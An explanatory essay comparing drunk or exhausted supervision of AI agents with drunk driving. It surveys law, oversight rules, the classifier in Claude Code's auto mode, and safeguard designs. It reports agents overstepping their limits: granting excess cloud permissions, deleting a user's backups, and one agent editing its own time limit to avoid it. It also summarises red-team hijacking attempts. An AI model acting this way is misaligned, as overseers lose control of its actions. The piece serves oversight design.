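| Who is harmed | Driver, passengers and strangers, sometimes fatally | User, employer, customers and strangers, mostly through lost money, data or privacy | Agent | Plausible |
| Feedback after a mistake | Usually within seconds | From seconds to months | Car | Plausible, based on a few incidents |

The car has the advantage on five points and the agent on four, but the points don't matter equally. If a user can really undo an action, a hidden hazard does little harm as long as somebody eventually finds it. If she can't, almost everything depends on the decision she makes beforehand, so it matters much more that the agent can wait.

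Waiting isn't always safe, though. An agent that stops before its first step has changed nothing, but one that stops halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave some records in each. If an agent has taken an online shop offline for repairs and then waits until morning for approval, the shop loses a night's sales. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues lists defining a "safe state" as an unsolved problem for systems that don't work in real time. For automated vehicles, it raises the similar question of whether a safe state exists and whether anyone can always enforce it.

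Skill is a less clear-cut difference. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* extends Bainbridge's point that unused skills deteriorate to office work, with the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. Drivers of automated cars could lose skill in the same way, but they knew how to drive to begin with. People can give an agent a task they have never known how to do, and being sober won't help them judge a command they don't understand.

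Feedback may matter more when people are drunk, because laboratory evidence suggests that they adjust less after their own mistakes. A driver who drifts out of her lane may feel a rumble strip or hear a horn, and each warning gives her another chance to realise that she shouldn't be driving. An agent's user could approve ten bad actions in a row and see only a list of completed tasks.

Experience can also mislead people in both activities. Most drunk drivers get home without crashing, and most drunken sessions with an agent probably end without harm. People may conclude that they can drive or supervise safely while drunk when they have just been lucky.

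### One drunk user, two approvals

Suppose a freelance web designer gets home from a dinner at midnight with a BAC of 0.08% and finds two requests from her agent.

The agent proposes rewriting the delivery page of a client's website. The new text wrongly says that delivery is free to every country, and she is too drunk to notice the mistake when she approves it. Her project uses version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file, and the page won't go live until she publishes it on Monday. On Sunday she rereads the page, spots the mistake and restores the old text, which takes her about ten minutes in all.

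The mistake would have done more harm if the project published every approved change automatically, because customers could have started ordering at five past twelve. She could still restore the old page in a minute on Sunday, but that wouldn't undo the consequences of the edit. Her client would have to honour the promise or disappoint everyone who had relied on it.

The agent also asks her to approve a £5,000 invoice payment, using bank details that came from a fraudster's email. She approves it. An instant bank transfer usually arrives within seconds, and she can't simply cancel it. Her bank may be able to recover or refund the money, but she can't control whether it does. On Sunday she notices that the supplier's account number has changed. If she had waited until then to decide, she would have caught the fraud before the money left her account.

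She was equally drunk both times and pressed the same key. A rough calculation shows how much more the drinking mattered for the payment:

added expected loss = chance of an error × fall in catch rate × cost if she misses it

Suppose one request in 100 contains an error like these, and drinking lowers her chance of catching it from 60% to 40%. If the page costs £10 of her time to correct, drinking adds an average of 0.01 × 0.2 × £10, or 2p, to the cost of approving it. For the payment, it adds 0.01 × 0.2 × £5,000, or £10. These probabilities are invented, but drinking adds 500 times as much for the payment whenever they are the same for both requests. Leaving the payment until morning would cost her nothing unless it was due that night.

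The reassuring argument therefore works well for this user if she can tell which requests to postpone. A payment is easy to recognise, but a command that runs a script is much harder to classify, and she has to classify it with the impaired judgement that made postponing it a good idea.

### When an agent controls a robot

Supervising an agent is most like driving when the agent controls something that moves. Suppose an agent steers a delivery robot through a warehouse at 1.5 metres per second. If a worker steps out six metres ahead and the robot fails to detect him, it will reach him in four seconds.

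An overseer who is watching needs 2.5 seconds to recognise the danger and press the stop button. The signal and the brakes take another 0.8 seconds, so the robot stops after 3.3 seconds, about a metre short of the worker. If alcohol slows the overseer by one second, the robot hits the worker. The same happens if she is sober but looks away for five seconds. These figures are also invented, but they show that a delay too short to matter at a permission prompt can matter as much here as on a road.

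Most of the other differences in the table also shrink or disappear. The hazard is visible, nobody can undo an injury, and the harm falls on whoever is nearby. The driving experiments at a BAC of 0.08% are therefore a better guide to supervising a robot than to reviewing code, although nobody seems to have tested drunk people supervising a robot that an AI agent controls.

Stopping a machine can be dangerous too. A drone that loses power falls, and a robot arm may drop whatever it is holding. Engineers therefore distinguish between cutting the power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it. They have to choose the right kind of stop when they design the machine, because an overseer won't have time to choose in an emergency.

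The overseer's location also matters. Somebody standing next to a robot can hear its motor and see the whole room. Langer and colleagues describe a job in which one person remotely supervises a fleet of automated vehicles while doing other work. She has to switch tasks whenever a vehicle needs help, and she has only limited information about its surroundings. Such a job can combine the dangers of driving with the drawbacks of watching several agents on a screen.

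The seminar's participants dealt with this by leaving urgent decisions to the vehicle. The remote overseer chooses a route, calls for help or tells the vehicle to enter a safe state. A slow overseer is mostly an inconvenience if the vehicle can reliably avoid collisions itself. Otherwise, the overseer has even less chance of preventing one than a drunk driver does, because the driver is at least looking at the road.

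### Who has to be sober?

The law generally treats a person who may have to take over a car as its driver. In California, the blood alcohol limit is 0.08%, and driving means intentionally making a vehicle move, even slightly. *AB 2502* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Senate Committee on Public Safety, says that a person in the driver's seat of a partly automated car who deliberately does anything to move it will probably count as driving. It would be much harder to prove that someone in the back seat of a fully autonomous car was driving.

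The bill would have made this explicit. Its final version covered cars that need constant supervision and cars that ask a person to take over, but not cars that never ask. It passed both chambers with no votes against. CalMatters' *AB 2502* (2026) records that the governor vetoed it on 27 September 2026 because undefined terms such as "driver support features" might make convictions harder. He also pointed out that the driver in the case that prompted the bill had already been convicted under existing law, so the veto doesn't mean people may use these cars while drunk.

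If lawmakers applied the bill's dividing line to AI agents, nearly every user would have to be sober, because almost any agent may need someone to step in. That would be absurd for an agent sorting holiday photos. The governor's objection would apply too, since a court would have to establish what the software could do before deciding whether someone was supervising it, and a user can switch an agent between manual approval and auto mode several times in an evening.

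Many cars also monitor their drivers. Regulation 157 from UNECE, a UN body, requires a Level 3 car to have detected at least two signs of an available driver within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it must warn her immediately and ask her to take over after at most 15 seconds of warning. The EU has required basic distraction monitoring in new vehicle types since July 2024 and extended this to all new vehicles in July 2026, according to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets separate requirements for systems that warn drowsy drivers. None of these rules requires the car to measure alcohol.

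#### Pilots and nuclear staff

US rules for pilots and nuclear staff are stricter than those for drivers. The federal regulation *§ 91.17 Alcohol or drugs* (eCFR) forbids aircraft crew to work within eight hours of drinking any alcohol or while under its influence. Their alcohol limit is 0.04%, half the usual limit for driving. Airline crew who test between 0.02% and 0.039% must also stop work temporarily.

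Nuclear staff fail an alcohol test at 0.04% too, but their limit falls to 0.03% after an hour at work and 0.02% after two hours, according to *§ 26.103 Determining a confirmed positive test result for alcohol* from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC. This makes sense because the body typically removes about 0.015 percentage points of alcohol an hour, so someone who still has 0.02% after two hours probably arrived with about 0.05%. The NRC's wider fitness-for-duty rules, in eCFR's *Part 26*, also cover fatigue.

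Nuclear operators, like an agent's overseer, spend much of their time watching automatic systems, and safety designers try to give them plenty of time to respond to an accident. US rules still require them to be more sober than drivers, which suggests that sobriety matters when a mistake could be catastrophic, even if there is enough time to respond. A mistake with an ordinary coding agent is far less serious, so the same alcohol limit would be hard to justify for everyone who uses one.

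#### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets no alcohol or rest limits for people who oversee high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override their output and bring them to "a halt in a safe state". The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but not alcohol or fatigue.

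The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. "Competence" more naturally refers to a person's general ability than to their condition at the time, though a court might decide that a drunk person isn't competent, or that the necessary support includes breaks.

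Developers could set such limits themselves. Article 14 allows them to specify oversight measures for the organisation to carry out, and Article 26 requires organisations to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions barred anyone from overseeing the system after drinking or for more than four hours at a time, organisations would apparently have to comply.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February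 2026, the researcher Johann Laux attributed the planned delay to missing technical standards, including standards for human oversight.

Laux also doubts that the easiest kind of standard would achieve much. An organisation could give its overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then tick a box to say it had instructed her. To find out whether the instructions worked, it would have to test her afterwards, which is slower and more expensive. Unlike a checklist, such a test could measure the effect of tiredness if it included people at the end of a long shift.

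Many everyday agents won't be subject to these duties even after 2028. An agent that writes code or tidies an inbox isn't high-risk just because it acts on its own. Purely private use is also exempt, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

#### Workplace rules

General employment law does more than the AI Act to keep overseers rested. The EU's Working Time Directive entitles most employees to 11 consecutive hours of rest in every 24, and Article 26 of the AI Act leaves such duties in place. But the directive protects workers rather than the systems they supervise, it doesn't cover self-employed people such as the web designer, and employees may still spend those 11 hours awake.

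Rules on alcohol at work vary between countries and employers. German accident-insurance rules, for example, forbid employees to drink so much that they could endanger themselves or others. This clearly applies to someone supervising a robot among other workers, but much less clearly to someone who might delete a database.

Such rules can also misplace blame. JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023) considers a car that alerts its driver to take over when no reasonable driver could do so within ten seconds. Laux describes a similar danger with AI, using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's fault. If an agent deletes a database in nine seconds while its overseer is drunk, people could easily blame the drinking, even though a sober overseer might not have stopped it either.

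Vehicle regulators are putting more of the responsibility on manufacturers. New UN rules on automated driving require them to have audited safety management systems and to monitor how their vehicles perform on real roads (UN News, 2026). The FIA, the international motoring federation, responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* by warning against underestimating the demands on people who must supervise such systems.

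### Which driving findings apply to agents?

Research on driving applies best to supervising an agent when it concerns how people regain attention and understanding. Drivers can put their hands on the wheel long before they understand the traffic, and an overseer can answer a prompt before she understands the task. A quick response is therefore poor evidence that either is fit to take over.

Takeover times for agents will be very different from those in a car, but they should also vary widely from person to person. A company that relies on someone answering an alarm at night should therefore plan for its slowest responders.

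Failures without a warning are probably an even bigger problem with agents, because a driver has reason to look at the road, while an agent's user may have started it so that she could do something else.

The finding that automated driving quickly makes people tired applies only partly to supervising an agent. It is a reasonable warning for someone who only watches an agent's live output. Someone who writes her own code while the agent runs is less likely to get drowsy, but she may miss what the agent is doing.

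The exact times from driving don't apply to supervising an agent, because a takeover time of 2.72 seconds or a warning of 12 to 15 seconds depends on the car's speed, the controls and the traffic. The extra delay for drivers holding a device is also specific to driving.

Driving studies suggest that alcohol would also impair someone supervising an agent, but they can't be used to set a safe limit. Drivers took over more slowly and drove worse at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, so it is reasonable to expect an overseer to do worse at that level too. The lack of a clear effect at 0.05% doesn't mean that she can safely approve a payment after two drinks, because the drivers never had to work out whether a line of text was dangerous.

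Practice seems to have opposite effects in the two activities. Drivers were about a second faster on their second takeover, whereas Anthropic's testers appeared to catch fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts. A likely reason is that drivers in these experiments had to act on every takeover request, while the testers could correctly approve nearly every prompt without reading it.

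## What can the agent and its interface do when the overseer may not be fit?

Few rules stop people from running an agent at home after a few drinks, so much of the protection has to come from the product. Developers can leave the overseer fewer decisions or ask for decisions at better times. They can also make mistakes easier to reverse, check whether the overseer is paying attention, and train the agent to hold back. But a measure that helps a busy person doesn't always help a drunk one.

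### Asking less of the person

In auto mode, an automated reviewer replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts. According to Anthropic's engineering post, each action the agent proposes goes through these steps:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command.
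2. Edits to files in the project folder also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that looks for dangerous actions. It first gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first verdict is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.
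5. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user has to approve actions manually.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages it has visited. This makes it hard for the agent, or an attacker's text on a web page, to persuade the classifier to allow a bad command. The classifier must also check whether the user authorised an action, not just whether it would help with the task. In one case, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been someone else's. Anthropic wants the classifier to block guesses like this.

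Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its users wanted. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The first verdict alone would have missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones.

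A person would have to refuse about 83% of such actions to match the classifier. None of the three reviewer groups compared earlier averaged that high, though they judged different actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

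This weakness matters more when the user is drunk, because the classifier looks for consent in what she types. If she clearly orders the agent to delete a live database, the classifier may treat the deletion as authorised. Auto mode therefore protects her from the agent's mistakes better than from her own. The exceptions are actions in what Anthropic calls a "hard deny" category, which the classifier should never approve, even on request. Sending secrets outside the company is one by default, and organisations can add others. A user can still switch out of auto mode or run the command herself, but that takes an extra, deliberate step.

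The return to manual approval is awkward if the person is the weaker check. Three blocks in a row usually mean that the agent keeps trying something the classifier considers dangerous. If wrong blocks were independent, a rate of 0.4% would produce three in a row only about once in 16 million tries, though they probably aren't, since an agent may retry much the same command. After three blocks, the person has to judge the most suspicious part of the session, although most of Anthropic's testers approved even a clearly dangerous command.

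An overseer may pay more attention to a prompt that follows hours of silence than to the sixtieth prompt of the evening. If she is asleep, the agent waits. When Claude Code runs in "headless" mode, with no screen for asking anyone, it ends the process instead. Ending the process or waiting until morning would be a better default when the overseer may be unfit to decide, though some work would be left unfinished.

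Two outside firms also attacked auto mode for Anthropic. Apollo Research shared its successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and the share of attacks the classifier missed then fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 720 times to hijack three Claude models with hidden instructions and never succeeded. These results are encouraging for a user who is too tired to notice a planted instruction, but they reveal little about an agent that goes too far on its own. The 17% figure is more relevant to that risk, although it predates those improvements.

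For somebody who is drunk or exhausted, safely following Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes personally means waiting.

### Asking at a better moment

If a user approves an agent's plan at 6 p.m. and then goes out for the evening, she has made one of the most important decisions while sober. Passi and Singh call this kind of preparation "steering". Before the agent starts, the user limits which folders and services it can access, sets a budget and specifies which steps need approval.

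An agent may not do the work the way its user expects. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly to represent them all, when it should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then for the group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the final figures passed the laboratory's check.

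A user who leaves an agent working overnight also has to specify when it should stop. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes the `/goal` command, which keeps Claude Code working until a second model decides that a condition has been met. The second model reads only the conversation and can't open files or run tests. "All tests in test/auth pass" is a good condition because the test results appear in the conversation, whereas the agent can satisfy "Finish the project" just by claiming to have finished. A tired person could easily type the second one, so it is better to write the condition before the evening starts.

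#### Reviewing work in batches

Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work, then showing the user all the changes at once. This interrupts her less often and lets her see how the steps fit together. She can also leave the review until morning, provided none of the changes have taken effect.

However, a batch can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidential birthplaces that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages with a total of 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take half an hour.

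A good summary can make the review much easier. One of the biologists checked an agent's analysis of walking flies by plotting the positions of the left and right front legs. The two lines should rise and fall alternately, so even a tired person might notice if they didn't. But the plot would still look normal if the agent's labels were off by a single video frame.

#### Adding a delay

A delay of a few seconds, unlike a delay until morning, is meant to make the user think. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking the user to record her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation, or to answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" This might help someone who has been clicking without reading, but someone who is drunk can answer the question badly and carry on.

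A longer delay can give the overseer time to sober up before she decides. If her BAC is 0.08% at midnight, it will typically be close to zero by about 5:20 a.m. If the agent holds a deletion until 9 a.m., she will probably be sober when she decides, though she may be hungover or short of sleep. A long delay also gives her time to notice that she approved something by mistake.

#### Involving other people

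A company can require a second person to approve high-stakes actions. Suppose a rested reviewer catches 60% of dangerous requests and a colleague who has been drinking catches 40%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would catch 76% between them. The real figure would probably be lower, because people tend to find the same commands hard to judge and each may assume the other has checked properly.

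Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person approving an agent's work shouldn't be the one who benefits from getting it done. This would remove the temptation to approve a doubtful step just to meet a deadline. Most home users can't arrange this, since they are working for themselves.

Companies can also schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and divide long agent runs into shifts. Each handover takes time, though, because the new overseer has to find out what the agent has been doing. A rested overseer who takes over in the middle of a problem may still be poorly informed about it.

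Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and tested none of these proposals themselves. Passi and Singh's recommendations came from observation, not a trial. The closest evidence comes mostly from the experiments and usage data described earlier:

| Measure | Closest evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Users reject plans more often than single actions | The agent may depart from the plan |
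| Fewer requests | Yan's participants didn't catch more overreaching actions when they had fewer to review | Some actions run unseen |
| Short pause | Responding more slowly didn't help people find rare targets in baggage scans | Irritation |
| Overnight hold | Sleep-deprived people's errors disappeared after a full night's sleep | Missed deadlines |
| Second approver | Searching in pairs didn't help people find rare targets in baggage scans | Another person's time |
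| Breaks | They helped in laboratory watching tasks, but airport screeners did as well without a 20-minute limit | Handovers |

The overnight hold looks the most promising for a drunk or exhausted overseer because only it gives her time to recover, but it is also the least suitable for urgent work.

### Making mistakes recoverable

An overseer can be slow or wrong without lasting harm if somebody can reverse the damage the next day. She has to arrange this in advance, but it then takes no effort from her when she is tired.

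A sandbox limits what an agent can damage, but Anthropic considers it a lot of work to maintain. The user has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the internet or other parts of the computer breaks the isolation. People may therefore turn the sandbox off for the tasks where they most need it.

Narrow permissions limit the agent's power even outside a sandbox. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, it tried to grant a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode caught the mistake, but if Claude's own login had lacked permission to grant that role, the attempt would have failed anyway. However, an agent with narrow permissions will sometimes get stuck on legitimate work, and a user working late at night may then be tempted to give it too much access.

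Backups are useful only if the agent can't delete them. Grigorev's agent deleted the backups too, but a copy in a separate account that the agent had no password for would have survived. Even then, restoring from a daily backup loses an average of 12 hours' work if the accident happens at a random time.

Developers can also replace irreversible actions with reversible ones. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old promotional emails. It recommends that the agent offer to archive them instead. If Yue's agent had archived her emails, she could have put them back. Some actions, such as payments, can't be replaced this way. Keeping everything also takes up space and may preserve data that the user wanted gone.

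A good stop button should work from any device, unlike the commands Yue sent from her phone, and without the agent's cooperation. People running an agent on a home computer could imitate OpenAI's Control Room by cancelling the agent's passwords and access keys from a phone, if they had practised while sober. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations decide in advance who may stop an agent and revoke its credentials.

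### Checking whether the person is fit

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, could operate websites and check whether its user was there. Its "watch mode" required the user to supervise it on certain sites, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reports that the agent paused when the user became inactive. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product and directs people to its successor, ChatGPT Work.

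Watch mode resembles the driver monitoring in a Level 3 car. But pausing an agent by mistake usually does little harm, so a developer could make the check quite strict.

Both systems mainly detect whether the person is available. They may classify a drunk user who keeps moving the mouse as active and a sober user who sits still to read a contract as inactive. An eye-tracking camera could help distinguish both users from someone who had left the room, but it might not show which one was drunk.

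#### Can software detect alcohol or fatigue?

Carmakers are working on this problem, but a convincing test is hard to run. *Development and Verification of a Testing Methodology for Driver Alcohol Intoxication Detection* (Jackson, Deiana and Periago, 2026) describes a procedure for testing alcohol detectors on a closed track or in a simulator. Volunteers drive sober, drink a measured dose of alcohol and drive again for 30 to 40 minutes. Researchers record their eye movements, faces, heart rate, breathing and steering, and compare these with breath-alcohol readings.

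The researchers were still analysing their results when they published, so the paper gives no accuracy figures. The procedure also excludes people whose drinking looks hazardous. This protects the volunteers, but a detector that works well on moderate drinkers might do worse on regular heavy drinkers, who may show fewer outward signs.

An agent's software would have less evidence of impairment than a car's, since it can't observe steering and often gets only typed text. The slowing can also be small. At a BAC of 0.08%, for example, simple reactions slow by about 10%, and a person's typing speed could easily change that much because she is using a different keyboard or eating dinner. Someone who has drunk less may plan badly without slowing down at all.

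Speech and video may reveal more about impairment than typing does, but they require a microphone or camera in the overseer's home or office. They can also record other people who never agreed to it. A detector might misclassify an illness, a disability or an unfamiliar accent as impairment if it hasn't been trained to distinguish them.

False alarms would be common even with a fairly good detector, because most users are sober most of the time. Suppose it flags 80% of drunk users and 5% of sober ones, and that 2% of sessions involve a drunk user. In 1,000 sessions, it would correctly flag 16 of the 20 drunk users and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 sober ones, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. That error rate may be acceptable if an alarm only postpones deletions until morning, but not if it sends a report to the user's employer.

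A developer could ask the user whether she has had a drink in the past few hours. This would be cheap, far less intrusive than a camera and more reliable than asking whether she feels fit. She could lie, but if she wants to avoid mistakes, she has a reason to tell the truth.

#### Testing the person's decisions instead

A system can detect bad decisions without identifying their cause. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or for a reviewer who stops requesting more information when the stakes rise. They also suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, and giving the overseer a break if she misses them. Anthropic used much the same method to measure its testers' catch rate.

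Canaries can show that a whole group is missing dangers, but it takes many of them to judge one person on one evening. Suppose an overseer catches 60% of canaries when rested and 40% when drunk, and the system suspends her approvals if she misses at least three out of five. It would suspend her about 32% of the time when she was rested and 68% of the time when she was drunk. More canaries would distinguish the two states better, but they would give her more prompts to answer.

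Canaries might also improve attention, as bursts of frequent targets did in the baggage-scan experiments, though probably at the cost of more false alarms.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. People may also learn to satisfy the measurement without reviewing any more carefully. For example, if a system flags quick approvals, a user can look at her phone for ten seconds before approving.

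### How OpenAI wants its agents to behave

OpenAI's rules for agents address several of these problems, though they apply whatever the user's condition. OpenAI added them to the Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The main rule is that an agent should act only within a scope it shares with the user, which covers what the agent may do, how much time or money it may spend and when it must ask. In one example, a user asks an agent to book a business trip to London, and the agent checks the dates, a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline before it starts.

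OpenAI also recognises that too many confirmations could lead users to approve everything automatically. It therefore wants agents to settle important uncertainties at the start and avoid asking about trivial steps. Before an irreversible action, an agent should consider making a backup, doing a trial run and recording what it does. It should also plan for being stopped halfway, which could prevent the kind of half-finished mess Grigorev was trying to clean up.

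If a user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not", the agent should generally ask before doing anything potentially damaging. Asking should help with drunken typing as well as ordinary slips, although the same drunk person has to answer the question.

For unattended work, the Model Spec requires every scope to include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the agent must stop until the user agrees to a new scope. This would limit how long an agent could keep working after its user fell asleep, but it would not help against a command that takes a few seconds.

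A timer is also of little use if the agent can change it. Passi and Singh describe a 2024 test of Sakana AI's research agent, the AI Scientist, in which some experiments exceeded their time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Developers should therefore put the timer where the agent can't change it.

Developers also have to decide what an agent should do when its user doesn't reply. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records that the agent could ask its user for feedback and, in some cases, continue without a reply. That is convenient for choosing a restaurant photo. Before an irreversible step, the agent should treat no reply as a refusal, because the user may be asleep.

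The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and the company says they don't yet fully follow it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports 15 test runs in which a rival agent, Claude Code, could have completed its task by destructive means. It asked a person in 11 runs and destroyed no data in any. This is a good sign, but an agent that destroyed data in 18% of such runs would still have a 5% chance of destroying none in 15. Asking also prevents harm only if the person gives a sensible answer.

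### What should an agent do if its user says she is drunk?

Suppose a user tells her agent at midnight that she has had a bottle of wine, then asks it to email her resignation to her boss. The agent could send the email, refuse, or save it as a draft and offer to send it in the morning.

The case for sending it is that the decision is hers. The Model Spec allows an agent to object politely when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but tells it to respect the user's final decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants models to follow applicable instructions even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy. Drinking doesn't take away a person's right to run her own life. An agent also can't tell how drunk she is, whether she has been planning to resign for months, or whether she is joking.

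The case for waiting is that her sober wishes count too. Waiting delays her resignation by only a few hours if she still wants it at 9 a.m., and saves her from a serious mistake if she doesn't. Her mention of the wine also gives the agent a reason to doubt that she will still want to resign tomorrow.

The argument for waiting is stronger when an action is irreversible and not urgent. It is much weaker if waiting would also do harm, because an agent that postpones a payment past its deadline has in effect made the decision for her. On this reasoning, an agent might respond as follows:

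| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Rewrite a web page | Do it, keep the old version and leave publishing until morning |
| Send a resignation letter | Save a draft and offer to send it at 9 a.m. |
| Pay an invoice due tonight | Compare the bank details with earlier payments, point out any change, then follow her decision |
| Freeze a stolen bank card | Do it at once |
| Stop working | Stop at once |

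The hardest case is when she insists on sending the letter. If one more click overrides the hold, a drunk person will probably click. But if she can't override it at all, the agent has taken control of her email, and many people would reasonably refuse to use such a product. The best solution is probably to let her choose, while she is sober, whether the hold will be easy to override or impossible to override before a set hour, so that the agent is enforcing her own decision.

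Such a rule should be a setting in the software, not just a message in the conversation. A message such as "I'm drunk, don't send anything tonight" could get lost when the software condenses the session, as Yue believes her instruction did. A separate program could enforce the hold even if the agent forgot the message.

An agent should be much more cautious about guessing that its user is drunk when she hasn't said so. Spelling mistakes and odd requests at 3 a.m. could come from someone with dyslexia, someone writing in a second language or a nurse on a night shift. The agent can ask for confirmation because the request is unclear or the action is irreversible, which are good reasons whether or not she has been drinking.

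Holding back too readily could also make people less safe. If mentioning a glass of wine makes the agent lecture its user or refuse harmless work, she will stop mentioning it. The agent would then lose the sign of impairment that is easiest to obtain and least intrusive. The agent does better to continue with the drafts and briefly explain which steps it is leaving until morning.

Developers could test this by giving a model the same tasks with and without a message saying that the user is drunk or hasn't slept. Some tasks should be reversible, some irreversible and some urgent. Ideally, the message would lead the model to postpone more of the irreversible steps that can wait, while doing just as much of the other work. The test should also run long enough for the software to condense the conversation, to check whether the agent still postpones those steps once the user's message is no longer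 included.
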